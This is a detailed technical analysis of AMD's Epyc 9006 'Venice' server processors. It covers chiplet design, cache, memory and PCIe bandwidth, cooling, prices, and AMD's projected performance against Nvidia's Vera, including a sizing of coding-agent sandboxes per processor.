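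The power figures depend more on AMD's assumptions. AMD assumes 400 watts for each 256-core processor here, but 600 watts in its performance estimate for the top model. At 400 watts, Venice has 1.28 threads per watt, 67 percent more than Turin's 0.77, but the advantage falls to 11 percent at 600 watts. A buyer therefore can't expect both the advertised agents per watt and the advertised performance at the same power setting.

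Few data centres can supply and cool 137 kilowatts in one rack. In another footnote, AMD assumes a limit of 100 kilowatts, which would allow about 31,000 cores at the Supermicro rack's efficiency. AMD says that, within this limit, a Venice rack holds 2.08 times as many cores as a Vera rack, and a Turin rack holds 1.86 times as many as a Vera rack. Venice's gain over Turin, AMD's previous generation, is therefore only about 12 percent.

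Judged by CPU time alone, 40,000 agents may be too low an estimate, because coding agents that use a tenth of a core each would leave most of the rack idle. Memory is a harder limit. Zheng and colleagues found that a coding agent's sandbox peaks at 2 to 4 GB, so reserving 4 GB for each of 43,008 agents would take about 172 terabytes, or about a terabyte per processor.

Agents also slow one another down. When Adiletta and colleagues ran eight agents on eight cores, the typical task took 16 to 20 percent longer than with one agent on one core, because the cores share cache and memory. They never put two agents on the same core, so they didn't measure the slowdown at one agent per thread.

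### How many sandboxes can 512 threads serve?

Suppose an operator runs coding agents on one Venice processor, and each sandbox keeps one thread busy a tenth of the time. Zheng and colleagues measured similar usage, averaging 7.6 percent of a core with one model and 13.2 percent with another. If demand never varied, the processor's 512 threads could serve 5,120 sandboxes.

Demand varies. If the sandboxes become busy independently of one another, the number busy at any moment has a standard deviation of √(*N* × 0.1 × 0.9). With 5,120 sandboxes, that is about 21, and demand exceeds 512 threads nearly half the time. With 4,500 sandboxes, the average is 450 and the standard deviation is 20, so 512 threads is about three standard deviations above the average, and the processor runs out of threads roughly 0.1 percent of the time.

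A server running real agents would support fewer sandboxes. A compiler may use four threads at once, and if every burst did so, the same margin would allow only about 1,000 sandboxes. If two threads sharing a core do 1.3 times the work of one, 256 cores do the work of 333 threads each with a core to itself, and the theoretical maximum falls from 5,120 sandboxes to about 3,300. Bursts may also coincide, for example when several agents get replies from the model at the same time.

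Memory would probably run out first. Zheng and colleagues found that each agent holds about 185 MB even when idle, so 4,500 agents would occupy 833 GB before any tool ran. Sixteen 64 GB modules, one for each of SP7's memory channels, provide about a terabyte. If the operator reserved 4 GB per sandbox, that would be enough for 256 sandboxes, or one per core. Zheng and colleagues calculated that their test machine, which had 24 cores and 128 GB of memory, would run out of memory at 32 to 64 agents, with less than 36 percent of the CPU in use.

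Operators can avoid part of this by sharing resources more efficiently. TideSand, software built by Li and colleagues, moves an agent's memory to disk while the model generates a response, and delays each tool call until enough cores are free. The delay has the same effect on the agent as a slow model response. On the same hardware, TideSand completed 3.8 to 10 times as much work as fixed reservations did, while tools ran at close to their normal speed. An operator who now reserves cores for every agent could therefore add many more agents before buying another processor.

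## How the package is built: chiplets, cache, memory and I/O

AMD showed the 256-core Venice at its Advancing AI event in July 2026. The package holds ten pieces of silicon, three fewer than the 192-core Turin. Eight are CCDs, each with 32 Zen 6c cores and 128 MB of L3 cache, and two are I/O dies. AMD's launch slides (2026) list the process as "2nm | 6nm". In *AMD EPYC Venice CPUs Stomp NVIDIA's Vera With 20% Faster Single-Core*, Mujtaba (2026) explains that the CCDs use the 2-nanometre process and the I/O dies use the 6-nanometre one. The I/O dies therefore stay on the same class of process as Turin's.

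Mujtaba also reports a total of up to 203 billion transistors. AMD's slides list a count for the MI455X GPU, 320 billion, but none for Venice. The one gigabyte of L3 cache holds about 8.6 billion bits. At six transistors per bit, that takes about 52 billion transistors, or a quarter of the reported total, not counting error correction and the circuits that manage the cache.

### Two kinds of CCD

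The high-frequency models use a different CCD, with 12 full-size Zen 6 cores and 48 MB of L3 cache. Eight of these CCDs make a processor with 96 cores and 384 MB of L3. The table compares the largest models of each kind with their Turin counterparts.

| | CCDs | Cores per CCD | L3 per CCD | Total L3 | L3 per core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venice, Zen 6c | 8 | 32 | 128 MB | 1,024 MB | 4 MB |
| Venice, Zen 6 | 8 | 12 | 48 MB | 384 MB | 4 MB |
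| Turin, Zen 5c | 12 | 16 | 32 MB | 384 MB | 2 MB |
| Turin, Zen 5 | 16 | 8 | 32 MB | 512 MB | 4 MB |

Turin's compact cores had half as much cache per core as its full-size ones. In Venice, both types have the same amount. The larger CCD also helps programs that share data between cores. A database that keeps 24 cores busy fits on one Zen 6c CCD, but on the 192-core Turin it would need two CCDs and pass data between them through the I/O die.

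It is less clear whether all 32 cores on a CCD share one cache. *AMD's Zen 6 EPYC Venice Pictured as a 256-Core Monster* (Mujtaba, 2026) describes each CCD in a picture of the chip as two complexes of 16 cores. If each complex had its own cache, a core could use only 64 MB directly. Wccftech's *AMD To Take Server IO To The Next-Level*, an account of a pre-launch leak, lists one complex per CCD, which would mean a shared 128 MB. The picture shows where the cores sit, but it doesn't rule out a cache shared by both groups.

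Reports also differ on whether the full-size Zen 6 models stop at 96 cores or go up to 128, as Turin's Zen 5 models did. AMD's specifications strongly support 96. AMD lists the Epyc 9686F with 96 cores and 384 MB of L3 cache, which is what eight complete 12-core CCDs provide. A 128-core version would need eleven CCDs, and even the 256-core flagship has eight. StorageReview's *AMD 6th Gen EPYC Venice* (2026) also gives 96 as the limit, but mentions a 128-core, 500-watt Venice in one of AMD's comparisons. That chip almost certainly uses Zen 6c cores, since four complete Zen 6c CCDs have 128.

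AMD has therefore cut the maximum number of full-size cores by a quarter, from 128 in Turin to 96. A customer who fully used a 128-core Epyc 9755 and wants to keep full-size cores will need more processors, unless each new core is at least a third faster.

### How the dies are connected

When a core needs data that isn't in its L3 cache, the request goes through an I/O die, as it did in Turin. Venice has two I/O dies to handle sixteen memory channels. According to Wccftech's leak, each has its own memory controllers, PCIe connections and security processor. An even split would give each one four CCDs and eight memory channels. Processors for SP8, the smaller socket, have eight channels and at most 128 cores, so they probably contain one I/O die and up to four CCDs.

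With two I/O dies, a core's request for data in memory attached to the other I/O die has to cross between the two, so it still helps to keep data close to the cores that use it.

AMD calls the links between its dies Infinity Fabric, and Wccftech's leak lists a fourth generation of it on the I/O dies. Mujtaba also identifies controllers for UCIe, an open standard for connecting dies inside a package. Neither report establishes whether AMD will use UCIe to connect the CCDs or reserve it for attaching other kinds of chiplet.

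Whatever the link, it has to carry about four times as much data to each CCD as in the 192-core Turin. Venice's memory can supply up to 1,638 GB/s, so each of the eight CCDs would have to take in about 205 GB/s for the cores to use all of it. In Turin, twelve CCDs shared 614 GB/s, or about 51 GB/s each. On Venice models with only four CCDs, each would have to take in 410 GB/s. If their links can't carry that much, the cores won't reach the bandwidth that AMD lists for the socket.

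### Switching off cores to change the cache

As with Turin, AMD can switch off some of a CCD's cores and leave all of its cache working. A model's active core count and total cache are usually enough to work out how AMD built it.

The Epyc 9176F has 16 cores and 192 MB of L3 cache. xpu.pub infers that the processor has four Zen 6 CCDs, each with four of its 12 cores active. The cache total supports this, because 192 MB is four times the 48 MB on a Zen 6 CCD but isn't a whole multiple of the 128 MB on a Zen 6c CCD. Each active core has 12 MB of L3 cache on average, three times as much as on the 96-core model.

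Its Turin counterpart, the 9175F, gave each core its own 32 MB of cache, so the new model has 62 percent less in total. The effect on a program depends on how many cores are busy. When all 16 are working on separate data, each gets about 12 MB instead of 32 MB. A single busy core on an otherwise idle CCD can fill most of the 48 MB, more than it could use on the 9175F.

Tom's Hardware lists 768 MB of L3 cache for both the 192-core Epyc 9966 and the 168-core 9846, which is the amount on six Zen 6c CCDs. If both use six, the 9966 would have every core active and the 9846 would have 28 active cores on each CCD.

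| Model | Cores | Total L3 | Likely CCDs | Active cores per CCD | L3 per core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9996 | 256 | 1,024 MB | 8 Zen 6c | 32 of 32 | 4 MB |
| 9966 | 192 | 768 MB | 6 Zen 6c | 32 of 32 | 4 MB |
| 9846 | 168 | 768 MB | 6 Zen 6c | 28 of 32 | 4.6 MB |
| 9686F | 96 | 384 MB | 8 Zen 6 | 12 of 12 | 4 MB |
| 9176F | 16 | 192 MB | 4 Zen 6 | 4 of 12 | 12 MB |

Switching off cores also lets AMD sell flawed CCDs. A die with three faulty cores can't go into the 256-core model, but it could be used in a 9846. This matters more for Venice than for Turin because Venice's dies are probably larger. Turin's 16-core CCD measures about 85 square millimetres. Doubling everything on it except the cache, dividing by TSMC's density gain of 1.15 and adding 128 MB of cache at the density TSMC reported for N2 gives a die of roughly 160 square millimetres. This estimate is rough because it assumes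 that a Zen 6c core needs no more transistors than a Zen 5c core. If a wafer had 30 random flaws and AMD had to discard every flawed die, it would lose about 8 percent of dies of that size, compared with about 4 percent of dies the size of Turin's.

For customers who need still more cache, AMD plans to ship the 9006X series, which stacks extra cache on the full-size CCDs, in the second half of 2027. The 96-core model will have 1,152 MB of cache, three times as much as the 9686F, with 144 MB on each CCD. The fourth-generation 96-core model with stacked cache had the same total but divided it among twelve CCDs with 96 MB each, so each core in the new chip will have 50% more cache on its own CCD.

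### MRDIMMs and memory bandwidth

Venice reaches its highest memory speed only with MRDIMMs. An ordinary server module carries its memory chips in one or more sets, called ranks. Only one rank sends data over the channel at a time, so the channel runs no faster than that rank can deliver. An MRDIMM reads from two ranks at once, and a buffer on the module sends a piece of data from each in turn. If each rank delivers 6,400 million pieces a second, the channel carries 12,800 million.

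The memory chips on an MRDIMM don't find data any faster, so a core that needs one small item from memory waits about as long as before. MRDIMMs help most when many cores read large amounts of data at once.

At 8 bytes per transfer, the total for the socket is:

16 channels × 12,800 million transfers per second × 8 bytes = 1,638.4 GB/s, or 1.64 TB/s

Venice runs ordinary DDR5 modules at up to 8,000 million transfers per second, and AMD lists 1,024 GB/s of memory bandwidth with these modules on its page for the 9996. The figures below for Intel's 128-core Xeon 6980P use the memory speed given in AMD's *World's Best Server CPU Portfolio for the Agentic AI Era*.

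| Processor and memory | Channels | Million transfers per second | Total | Per core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venice, 256 cores, MRDIMM | 16 | 12,800 | 1,638 GB/s | 6.4 GB/s |
| Venice, 256 cores, ordinary DDR5 | 16 | 8,000 | 1,024 GB/s | 4.0 GB/s |
| Turin, 192 cores, ordinary DDR5 | 12 | 6,400 | 614 GB/s | 3.2 GB/s |
| Xeon 6980P, 128 cores, MRDIMM | 12 | 8,800 | 845 GB/s | 6.6 GB/s |

These are theoretical maximums, and real programs get less. Venice has nearly twice the bandwidth of the Intel chip per socket but slightly less per core. With ordinary modules, each Venice core gets 25 percent more bandwidth than a core in the 192-core Turin, but less than the 4.8 GB/s per core of the 96-core Genoa from 2022. Most of the improvement per core depends on buying MRDIMMs.

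AMD describes Venice as the first x86 processor with "JEDEC MRDIMM". JEDEC is the industry body that sets memory standards. Intel's Xeon 6 already used MRDIMMs at 8,800 million transfers per second, so AMD's claim can only apply to the JEDEC version of the standard.

In AMD's own tests, switching to MRDIMMs raised the 9996's scores, which StorageReview reports relative to the Xeon 6980P. The score rose from 2.81 to 3.13 (11 percent) in GROMACS, a program that simulates molecules, and from 2.25 to 2.90 (29 percent) in WRF, a weather model. The modules provide 60 percent more bandwidth, so memory was only part of what limited either program. A web server whose data mostly fits in the cache would probably gain less than GROMACS did.

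AMD used ordinary DDR5-8000 when it tested the 9996 on the agent workloads in *Agentic AI* (2026). It specified faster MRDIMMs, at 12,800, for its estimate of the chip's SPECrate score.

Running memory at its top speed also limits how much a server can hold. Gigabyte, which makes servers for Venice, gives the 1.6 TB/s figure for one MRDIMM per channel, or sixteen per processor. With 256 GB modules, that would provide 4 TB. Turin could take two modules on each of its twelve channels, and AMD put its maximum at 6 TB with modules of that size. Fitting 6 TB next to one SP7 processor would require larger modules or another way to attach memory. SP8 has half as many channels but takes two modules on each, so it also holds sixteen.

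### PCIe 6.0 and the number of lanes

Venice connects to GPUs, drives and network cards over PCIe 6.0, which carries 64 gigabits per second on each lane, twice as much as PCIe 5.0. It doubles the rate by using four voltage levels instead of two, so each signal represents two bits instead of one. Because the four levels are closer together, noise causes more errors, and the standard adds error-correcting codes to compensate.

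A GPU normally uses 16 lanes, which carry up to 128 GB/s in each direction at PCIe 6.0 speed, compared with 64 GB/s at PCIe 5.0 speed. Sending a 60 GB language model from main memory to a GPU would take at least 0.47 seconds over PCIe 6.0, down from 0.94. The GPU has to support PCIe 6.0 as well, because a connection runs at the speed of the slower device.

An SP7 server probably has 96 lanes with one processor and 128 with two, but sources disagree on the one-socket figure. xpu.pub gives 96 and StorageReview gives 128. AMD's specification pages list 96 for the 9996 and 128 for the 9686F, although both chips fit SP7 and work alone or in pairs. A footnote to AMD's overview of the series gives 128 lanes for a server with two processors, and Wccftech's leak had 96 for one socket and 128 for two.

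AMD's documents therefore best support a count of 96 lanes for one processor and 128 for a pair. The 128 on the 9686F's page is probably the total for two sockets, though AMD may have enabled more lanes on that model. Each processor in a pair would have 64 lanes for devices and presumably use its other 32 to connect to the second processor. According to StorageReview, some two-socket GPU servers narrow the connection between the processors to free more lanes, for a total of 160. Turin already allowed this, and Supermicro's *CPU Information* lists 160 as Turin's maximum.

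A one-socket Venice server has 96 PCIe lanes, compared with 128 for a one-socket Turin server, but its total PCIe bandwidth is 50 percent higher, at 768 GB/s in each direction instead of 512. A two-socket Venice server has 128 lanes, the same number as a two-socket Turin server, and twice the bandwidth. Six GPUs using 16 lanes each take up all 96 lanes of a single Venice processor, leaving none for network cards or drives, so a server with eight GPUs needs a second processor or switches that let devices share lanes.

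SP8 is a smaller socket than SP7 but has more lanes, with 128 for a single processor. That suits storage servers, which connect many drives and need few cores.

Venice also has two features that reduce the work cores do to move data. Normally a network card writes an incoming request to main memory, and a core then has to fetch it. Smart Data Cache Injection puts the request straight into the processor's cache. SDXI copies blocks of memory without occupying a core. StorageReview says SDXI can also take over encryption work that would otherwise need 30 to 50 cores, or up to a fifth of a 256-core chip. Only a server that encrypts an unusually large amount of data would save that many.

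### Adding memory with CXL 3.1

Compute Express Link (CXL) lets a server attach extra memory through its PCIe lanes. Programs can read this memory directly, like the modules beside the processor, whereas data on a drive must first be copied into main memory. AMD's 8 TB limit for Turin consisted of 6 TB in ordinary modules and 2 TB on eight CXL cards. Such cards could make up for the smaller number of module slots on SP7.

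The extra memory responds more slowly because each request has to cross the PCIe link and pass through a controller on the card. Bandwidth is less of a problem, since eight PCIe 6.0 lanes carry 64 GB/s in each direction and a channel of ordinary DDR5-8000 carries 64 GB/s in total. But eight cards with eight lanes each use 64 of the server's 96 lanes.

CXL suits data that programs keep but rarely use, such as the memory of idle coding agents. Moving most of that data to CXL cards would leave the faster memory modules for agents that are running tools. The operating system has to choose what to move, and a wrong choice slows the agent down when it resumes. AMD also offers a memory feature called MEXT, which it described in more detail in November 2026.

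Turin supports CXL 2.0, and Venice supports CXL 3.1, which doubles the data rate along with PCIe. According to Gigabyte, CXL 3.1 also lets several servers share the same memory and lets devices exchange data directly over a CXL network. Both features need compatible switches and devices, so a customer who adds one memory card to one server will mainly notice the higher speed.

### Encrypted virtual machines and trusted devices

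Cloud companies divide a server into virtual machines and rent them to different customers. The software that manages the virtual machines can normally read all of their memory, so a customer has to trust the cloud company and everyone with access to its systems. AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) reduces the need for that trust by encrypting each virtual machine's memory with a separate key and keeping the keys inside the chip. An administrator who copies the memory gets only encrypted data.

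SEV dates from the first Epyc in 2017. AMD says that Google Cloud offered the first encrypted virtual machines on the second generation in 2020, and that customers can use SEV without changing their programs.

A device such as a GPU can't read memory that only the processor can decrypt, so a virtual machine has to copy its data into an unprotected area first. It can encrypt the copy in software, but that takes time, and the GPU's link may sit idle while the cores prepare the data. A standard called TDISP makes the copy unnecessary. The device proves its identity and reports which firmware it is running. If the virtual machine accepts the report, the two set up an encrypted connection, and the processor lets the device read and write the virtual machine's protected memory directly.

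A bank could use this to run a model on rented GPUs without exposing its customers' records to the cloud company. The GPU has to support TDISP too, and AMD notes that the server maker or cloud provider must enable the security features. The bank still has to trust AMD and the GPU maker, because their hardware does the checking.

StorageReview traces TDISP, which AMD uses for trusted device connections, to Turin and lists other security features as new to Venice. Venice checks its firmware at start-up with longer RSA keys and with algorithms designed to resist quantum computers, and it adds defences against attackers with physical access to the server. AMD has also obtained certification under FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic hardware and software, at the lowest of its four levels. Device Provenance gives each chip a manufacturing history that a buyer can verify, which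 could help expose a counterfeit or a part swapped during delivery.

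## Models, clock speeds, power and prices, July to November 2026

AMD sells four families of Venice processors under the Epyc 9006 name. They differ in socket, core types, cache and memory. Only the SP7 family went on sale in November 2026, and by then AMD had raised the clock speeds of almost every model in it.

### The four families

| Family | Most cores | Memory | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
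| 9006 SP7 | 256 | 16 channels | Agents, cloud servers, GPU hosts |
| 9006 SP8 | 128 | 8 channels | Business servers, storage |
| 9006X | 96 | 16 channels | Simulation and technical computing |
| 9006 LP, "Verano" | 72 | 24 low-power channels | GPU hosts |

SP8, due in the first half of 2027, has the most models, with 22 ranging from 8 to 128 cores. According to xpu.pub, these chips replace AMD's Epyc 8000 series, which suited telecoms equipment with strict heat limits. The eight-core 9016 is meant for storage servers and similar machines.

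AMD's page for the 128-core 9736, an SP8 chip, lists full-speed MRDIMMs (the faster memory modules) and 819 GB/s of bandwidth. That is 6.4 GB/s per core, as much as in the 256-core Epyc 9996. TechSpot's *AMD's new Epyc Venice lineup starts at $700* (2026) says SP8 doesn't take MRDIMMs, but AMD is the better authority on its own chip.

The 9736 has half as many cores as the 9996 and also half as much L3 cache per core, 2 MB instead of 4 MB. Its 128 cores would fill four Zen 6c CCDs, which have 512 MB of L3 in total, but AMD lists only 256 MB, so AMD has probably disabled half the cache on each CCD. The 9746, another 128-core SP8 chip, has the full 512 MB.

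The 9006X gets its 1,152 MB of L3 cache from eight Zen 6 CCDs. According to Rißka's *AMD Epyc 9006 „Venice“*, AMD places 96 MB of extra cache under each one, for a total of 8 × (48 + 96) MB. ServerNews' *AMD EPYC Venice 9006* (2026) reports that the compact Zen 6c cores don't support stacked cache, which explains why this family stops at 96 cores.

Verano's largest model has fewer cores than the largest models in the other lines because a GPU host needs fast cores more than it needs many. Tom's Hardware's *AMD’s 256-core Epyc 9996 ‘Venice’ claims up to a 3.4x jump* lists up to 72 cores, a peak of 5 GHz and 24 channels of LPDDR5X memory on small removable modules. LPDDR channels are usually narrower than DDR5 channels, so 24 of them don't necessarily carry more data than SP7's sixteen. LPDDR5X uses less power than DDR5, which leaves more of the rack's supply for GPUs. StorageReview says some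 customers will also use Verano for general computing where performance per watt of the whole system matters most.

### The SP7 models and the November revision

AMD published specifications for nine SP7 models in July and marked the list "Subject to Change". The table gives those figures, plus those for the 9956 and the revised 9686F. The core types are inferred from each model's cache and clock speeds.

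| Model | Cores | Core type | Base / boost (GHz) | L3 cache | TDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9996 | 256 | Zen 6c | 2.55 / 4.1 | 1,024 MB | 600 W |
| 9956 | 256 | Zen 6c | 1.7 / not in July list | probably 1,024 MB | 400 W |
| 9966 | 192 | Zen 6c | 2.9 / 4.0 | 768 MB | 600 W |
| 9846 | 168 | Zen 6c | 2.85 / 3.7 | 768 MB | 500 W |
| 9756 | 128 | Zen 6c | 3.15 / 4.0 | 512 MB | 500 W |
| 9656 | 96 | Zen 6c | 3.05 / 3.7 | 512 MB | 400 W |
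| 9G76 | 96 | Zen 6 | 3.4 / 4.8 | 384 MB | 500 W |
| 9686F, July | 96 | Zen 6 | 3.4 / 5.0 | 384 MB | 500 W |
| 9686F, November | 96 | Zen 6 | 4.05 / 5.3 (reported) | 384 MB | 600 W (reported) |
| 9586F | 64 | Zen 6 | 3.75 / 5.0 | 384 MB | 500 W |
| 9556 | 64 | probably Zen 6 | 2.75 / 4.3 | 384 MB | 300 W |

AMD makes the 9G76 for Helios, its rack of GPUs and host processors. The 9556's power limit may have changed after July, because TechSpot reported in September that the lowest limit for any SP7 model was 400 watts.

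At launch, ServerNews reported that the 9686F peaked at 5.3 GHz instead of 5.0, and that nearly every SP7 model ran about 100 MHz faster than AMD's preliminary figures. The 100 MHz increase is probably in boost clocks. On the 9996, it amounts to about 2.5 percent, too little for most customers to notice.

The change to the 9686F is much larger. Its base clock reportedly rose by 19 percent, from 3.4 to 4.05 GHz, and its power limit by 20 percent, from 500 to 600 watts. These figures are less certain than those for the 9996 because AMD's product page listed the July specification, with the 500-watt limit, before the revision. If they are right, AMD got most of the extra speed by letting each core use more power, 6.25 watts instead of 5.2. A customer who had planned a server around a 500-watt 9686F would need to recheck its cooling.

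Of the two 96-core models, the 9656 has compact cores and uses 400 watts, while the 9686F has full-size cores. According to the November figures, the 9686F's base clock is a third higher and its boost clock 43 percent higher, but it uses 50 percent more power and has less cache. A database running a few demanding queries would benefit from the 9686F, while a web server handling many small requests might do nearly as well on the 9656.

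At least one SP8 entry in the July tables was probably a mistake. Tom's Hardware gave the 64-core 9526 and 9536P identical speeds and a 300-watt limit, but AMD lists the 9526 with a lower base clock of 2.75 GHz and a 220-watt limit. Its table also has 21 SP8 models, while AMD's full list has 22. Someone may have merged the 9526 with a regular 9536, which would explain both discrepancies.

### The same 256 cores at 600 and 400 watts

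The 9996 and the 9956 have the same number of cores but different power limits. The base clock is roughly the speed that all the cores can hold under a typical heavy load within the power limit, so it is the better guide to how fast a fully loaded server runs. The last column shows the sum of all the cores' base clocks divided by the power.

| Model | Cores | Base clock | Power | Watts per core | Total GHz per watt |
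|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venice 9996 | 256 | 2.55 GHz | 600 W | 2.34 | 1.09 |
| Venice 9956 | 256 | 1.7 GHz | 400 W | 1.56 | 1.09 |
| Turin 9965 | 192 | 2.25 GHz | 500 W | 2.60 | 0.86 |

The 9956 uses a third less power than the 9996 and its base clock is a third lower, so both chips get the same total clock speed per watt. This is slightly surprising, because slower cores can run at a lower voltage and should do more work per watt. The I/O dies may be part of the explanation, since they use power however fast the cores run. If they took 100 watts in both chips, the cores would have 500 watts in the 9996 and 300 in the 9956, so the 9956's cores would reach 67 percent of the speed on 60 percent of the power.

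Both Venice chips provide 26 percent more total clock speed per watt than Turin's 9965. The 9956 has about the same total as the 9965, 435 GHz against 432, on 100 watts less. The 9996 has a total 51 percent higher than the 9965's, on 100 watts more. These ratios leave out the change in IPC, so they describe only part of the difference between the generations.

On a busy server, a job that occupies a core for 10 seconds at 2.55 GHz would take 15 seconds at 1.7 GHz, if memory doesn't limit its speed. A long compilation would take much longer at the lower clock, but an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model would slow down only a little. When few cores are busy, both chips can run well above their base clocks.

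The 9996 can also run at lower power. *Specyfikacja techniczna układów Venice* (Wedelek, 2026) gives its configurable range as 400 to 600 watts, wider than the 450 to 500 watts AMD allows for the 9965. An operator could run the 9996 at 400 watts in an older server room and raise the limit after improving the cooling. At 400 watts it would presumably perform much like a 9956.

### Cooling a 600-watt processor

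Chiappetta (2026), in *AMD EPYC 9006 Venice Unveiled*, counts the rise in power to 600 watts as one of the family's two drawbacks. Almost all the electricity a processor uses turns into heat, so the increase makes air cooling harder in a thin server or a full rack, but doesn't by itself rule it out.

A litre of air absorbs about 1.2 joules for each degree it warms. If the air warms by 15 °C on its way through the heat sink, each litre removes 18 joules, so a 600-watt chip needs about 33 litres a second, a 500-watt chip 28 and a 400-watt chip 22. Fan power rises with roughly the cube of the airflow, so pushing 20 percent more air through the same server takes about 73 percent more fan power.

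The heat sink also has to pass the heat to the air fast enough. If the processor's lid must stay below 70 °C and the air enters at 25 °C, the heat sink can allow a rise of only 0.075 °C per watt at 600 watts, compared with 0.11 at 400 watts. A second 600-watt processor directly behind the first receives air that is already 15 °C warmer, which lowers its limit to 0.05. Air cooling at 600 watts is therefore most practical in a tall server with large heat sinks, cool incoming air and processors side by side. A server one rack unit high, about 4.4 centimetres, has little room for large heat sinks. An operator who wants thin, air-cooled servers would do better with a 400-watt SP7 model or one of the smaller SP8 chips, which go down to 130 watts.

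Rack power is another limit, and AMD names it first among the constraints on its customers. An air-cooled rack might have 20 kilowatts available, and its two-socket servers might need 200 watts per processor for memory, fans and other components.

| Processor | Servers in 20 kW | Cores | Total of base clocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venice 9996 | 12 | 6,144 | 15,667 GHz |
| Venice 9956 | 16 | 8,192 | 13,926 GHz |
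| Turin 9965 | 14 | 5,376 | 12,096 GHz |

The 9956 fits a third more cores into the rack, but the 9996 has about 13 percent more total clock speed because its smaller number of servers uses less power for memory and fans. The 9996 rack uses 24 processors instead of 32. It has 14 percent more cores than the same rack with Turin, close to the 12 percent in AMD's comparison at 100 kilowatts. The number of cores in a rack already at its power limit therefore rises by much less than the number per chip, which goes from 192 to 256.

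Air cooling becomes impractical at power levels well below those of the densest Venice racks. The 137-kilowatt Supermicro rack in AMD's agent comparison would need about 7,600 litres of air a second at the same 15 °C rise. Water absorbs roughly 3,500 times as much heat per litre, so less than a litre a minute can cool a 600-watt processor if the water warms by 10 °C. Liquid cooling requires pipes, pumps and a way to get rid of the heat outside the server, which an older server room may not have.

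### List prices

Rißka reported the top price, $14,904 for the 9996, on 23 July. By the end of September AMD had listed prices for 31 models, nine for SP7 and 22 for SP8, starting at $700 for the eight-core 9016. These prices were for orders of a thousand, and TechSpot noted that they were not final.

| Model | Socket | Cores | List price | Price per core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9996 | SP7 | 256 | $14,904 | $58.22 |
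| 9966 | SP7 | 192 | $14,079 | $73.33 |
| 9686F | SP7 | 96 | $11,434 | $119.10 |
| 9556 | SP7 | 64 | $8,008 | $125.13 |
| 9746 | SP8 | 128 | $11,679 | $91.24 |
| 9736 | SP8 | 128 | $10,639 | $83.12 |
| 9736P | SP8 | 128 | $9,989 | $78.04 |
| 9526 | SP8 | 64 | $7,123 | $111.30 |
| 9256 | SP8 | 24 | $2,501 | $104.21 |
| 9016 | SP8 | 8 | $700 | $87.50 |
| Turin 9965, current price | SP5 | 192 | $11,988 | $62.44 |

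The 9996 costs only $825 more than the 9966, or about $13 for each of the 64 additional cores. Both use 600 watts. The 9966 makes sense mainly for customers who pay for software by the core or need its higher base clock.

Venice's per-core price advantage over Turin depends on whether Turin's launch price or current price is used. At its launch price of $14,813, Turin's 9965 cost $77 per core, a third more than Venice's 9996 does. AMD now lists the 9965 at $11,988, which makes the 9996 only 7 percent cheaper per core. Venice's 192-core model, the 9966, lists for $2,091 more than the 9965, which has the same number of cores. A company that already owns SP5 servers would also have to buy a new board to use the 9966.

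Models whose names end in P work only in single-socket servers and cost less. AMD puts the discount at 6 percent for the 9736P, while TechSpot calculates 26 percent for the 32-core 9356P. Fast cores and extra cache raise the price. The 16-core 9176F has four times the cache of the 16-core 9116 and costs more than three times as much.

Electricity matters less than the purchase price at these levels. A 9996 that draws 600 watts all year uses 5,256 kilowatt-hours, which costs about $526 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, excluding cooling. Running it at 400 watts would save about $175 a year.

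Chiappetta still gave the price as "TBD" on 10 November, the day the SP7 chips became generally available. The September list is therefore the best guide to prices, but it predates the 9686F's faster specification. It also covers only nine SP7 models, so it probably has no price for the 9956. Large cloud companies negotiate their own prices, so the list matters most to smaller buyers.

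## AMD's performance claims before release, June to September 2026

Before Venice went on sale, AMD published three main sets of performance figures for it. In June it projected how much work a rack of Venice servers would do compared with a rack of Nvidia's Vera. In July it measured the 256-core Epyc 9996 on the kinds of work that AI agents create. In a September white paper, it put the 9996's SPECrate 2026 score at 2.24 times Vera's. Nvidia published its own results for Vera in July, and later its own estimates for Venice.

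### The rival processors

Vera has 88 Olympus cores, Nvidia's own Arm design, and runs 176 threads. According to Nvidia, all the cores sit on one die and share 164 MB of L3 cache, so a core never has to fetch data from another core chiplet. Vera's LPDDR5X memory provides up to 1.2 TB/s of bandwidth, or about 14 GB/s per core, more than twice what the 9996 has with its fastest modules. Quartz (2026) gives Vera's power range as 250 to 450 watts. Nvidia sells only one model, and designed it to finish each thread's work quickly even when every core is busy.

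Intel's Xeon 6980P is an x86 processor with 128 cores and 256 threads, fewer cores than Intel's 288-core Xeon 6+. Futurum Group's *Can AMD EPYC Extend Its Lead Over Vera and Xeon* points out that AMD left out the Xeon 6+, and that Intel has proposed a rack with 36,864 cores.

Amazon designs the Arm-based Graviton5 for its own cloud and rents it out there. It has 192 cores with one thread each. AMD rented a whole server to test the processor, so AMD had to accept Amazon's settings, although it could tune its own machines.

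### The June projection of 3.3 times Vera

AMD's *Agentic AI Needs Rack-Scale CPU Performance* (9 June 2026) projected that a 100-kilowatt rack of 256-core Venice servers would do 3.3 times the work of a 100-kilowatt rack of Vera servers. AMD argued against comparing the speed of single processors because customers are limited by the power and space of a rack. That argument is reasonable, but AMD had measured neither Venice nor Vera for the projection.

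AMD's *Performance Projections Methodology* (2026) describes the calculation. AMD estimated Vera's performance by multiplying its older results for a server with two 72-core Grace chips, Vera's predecessor, by 1.63. It estimated Venice's performance by multiplying Turin's results by about 1.7. It then multiplied each server's estimated performance by the number of servers that would fit within 100 kilowatts. The table shows the results, with Vera's rack set to 1.

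| Workload | Xeon 6980P | Turin 9965 | Venice | Venice over Turin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPECrate 2017, integer | 1.47 | 1.60 | 2.40 | 1.50 |
| Java business software | 2.34 | 2.93 | 3.76 | 1.28 |
| Web serving (NGINX) | 1.18 | 2.37 | 3.30 | 1.39 |
| Key-value store (Redis) | 1.31 | 2.23 | 3.10 | 1.39 |
| Caching (Memcached) | 0.93 | 2.49 | 3.47 | 1.39 |
| Relational database | 1.99 | 2.91 | 4.05 | 1.39 |
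| Geometric mean | 1.46 | 2.37 | 3.30 | 1.39 |

The geometric mean is the sixth root of the product of the six results, which keeps one very large result from dominating the average. Venice's gain over Turin is the same in four of the six rows, almost certainly because AMD applied one general factor to all four.

AMD assumed that a Venice server uses 1.41 times as much power as a Vera server. This assumption doesn't favour Venice, because the processors' top power limits, 600 and 450 watts, differ by a factor of only 1.33.

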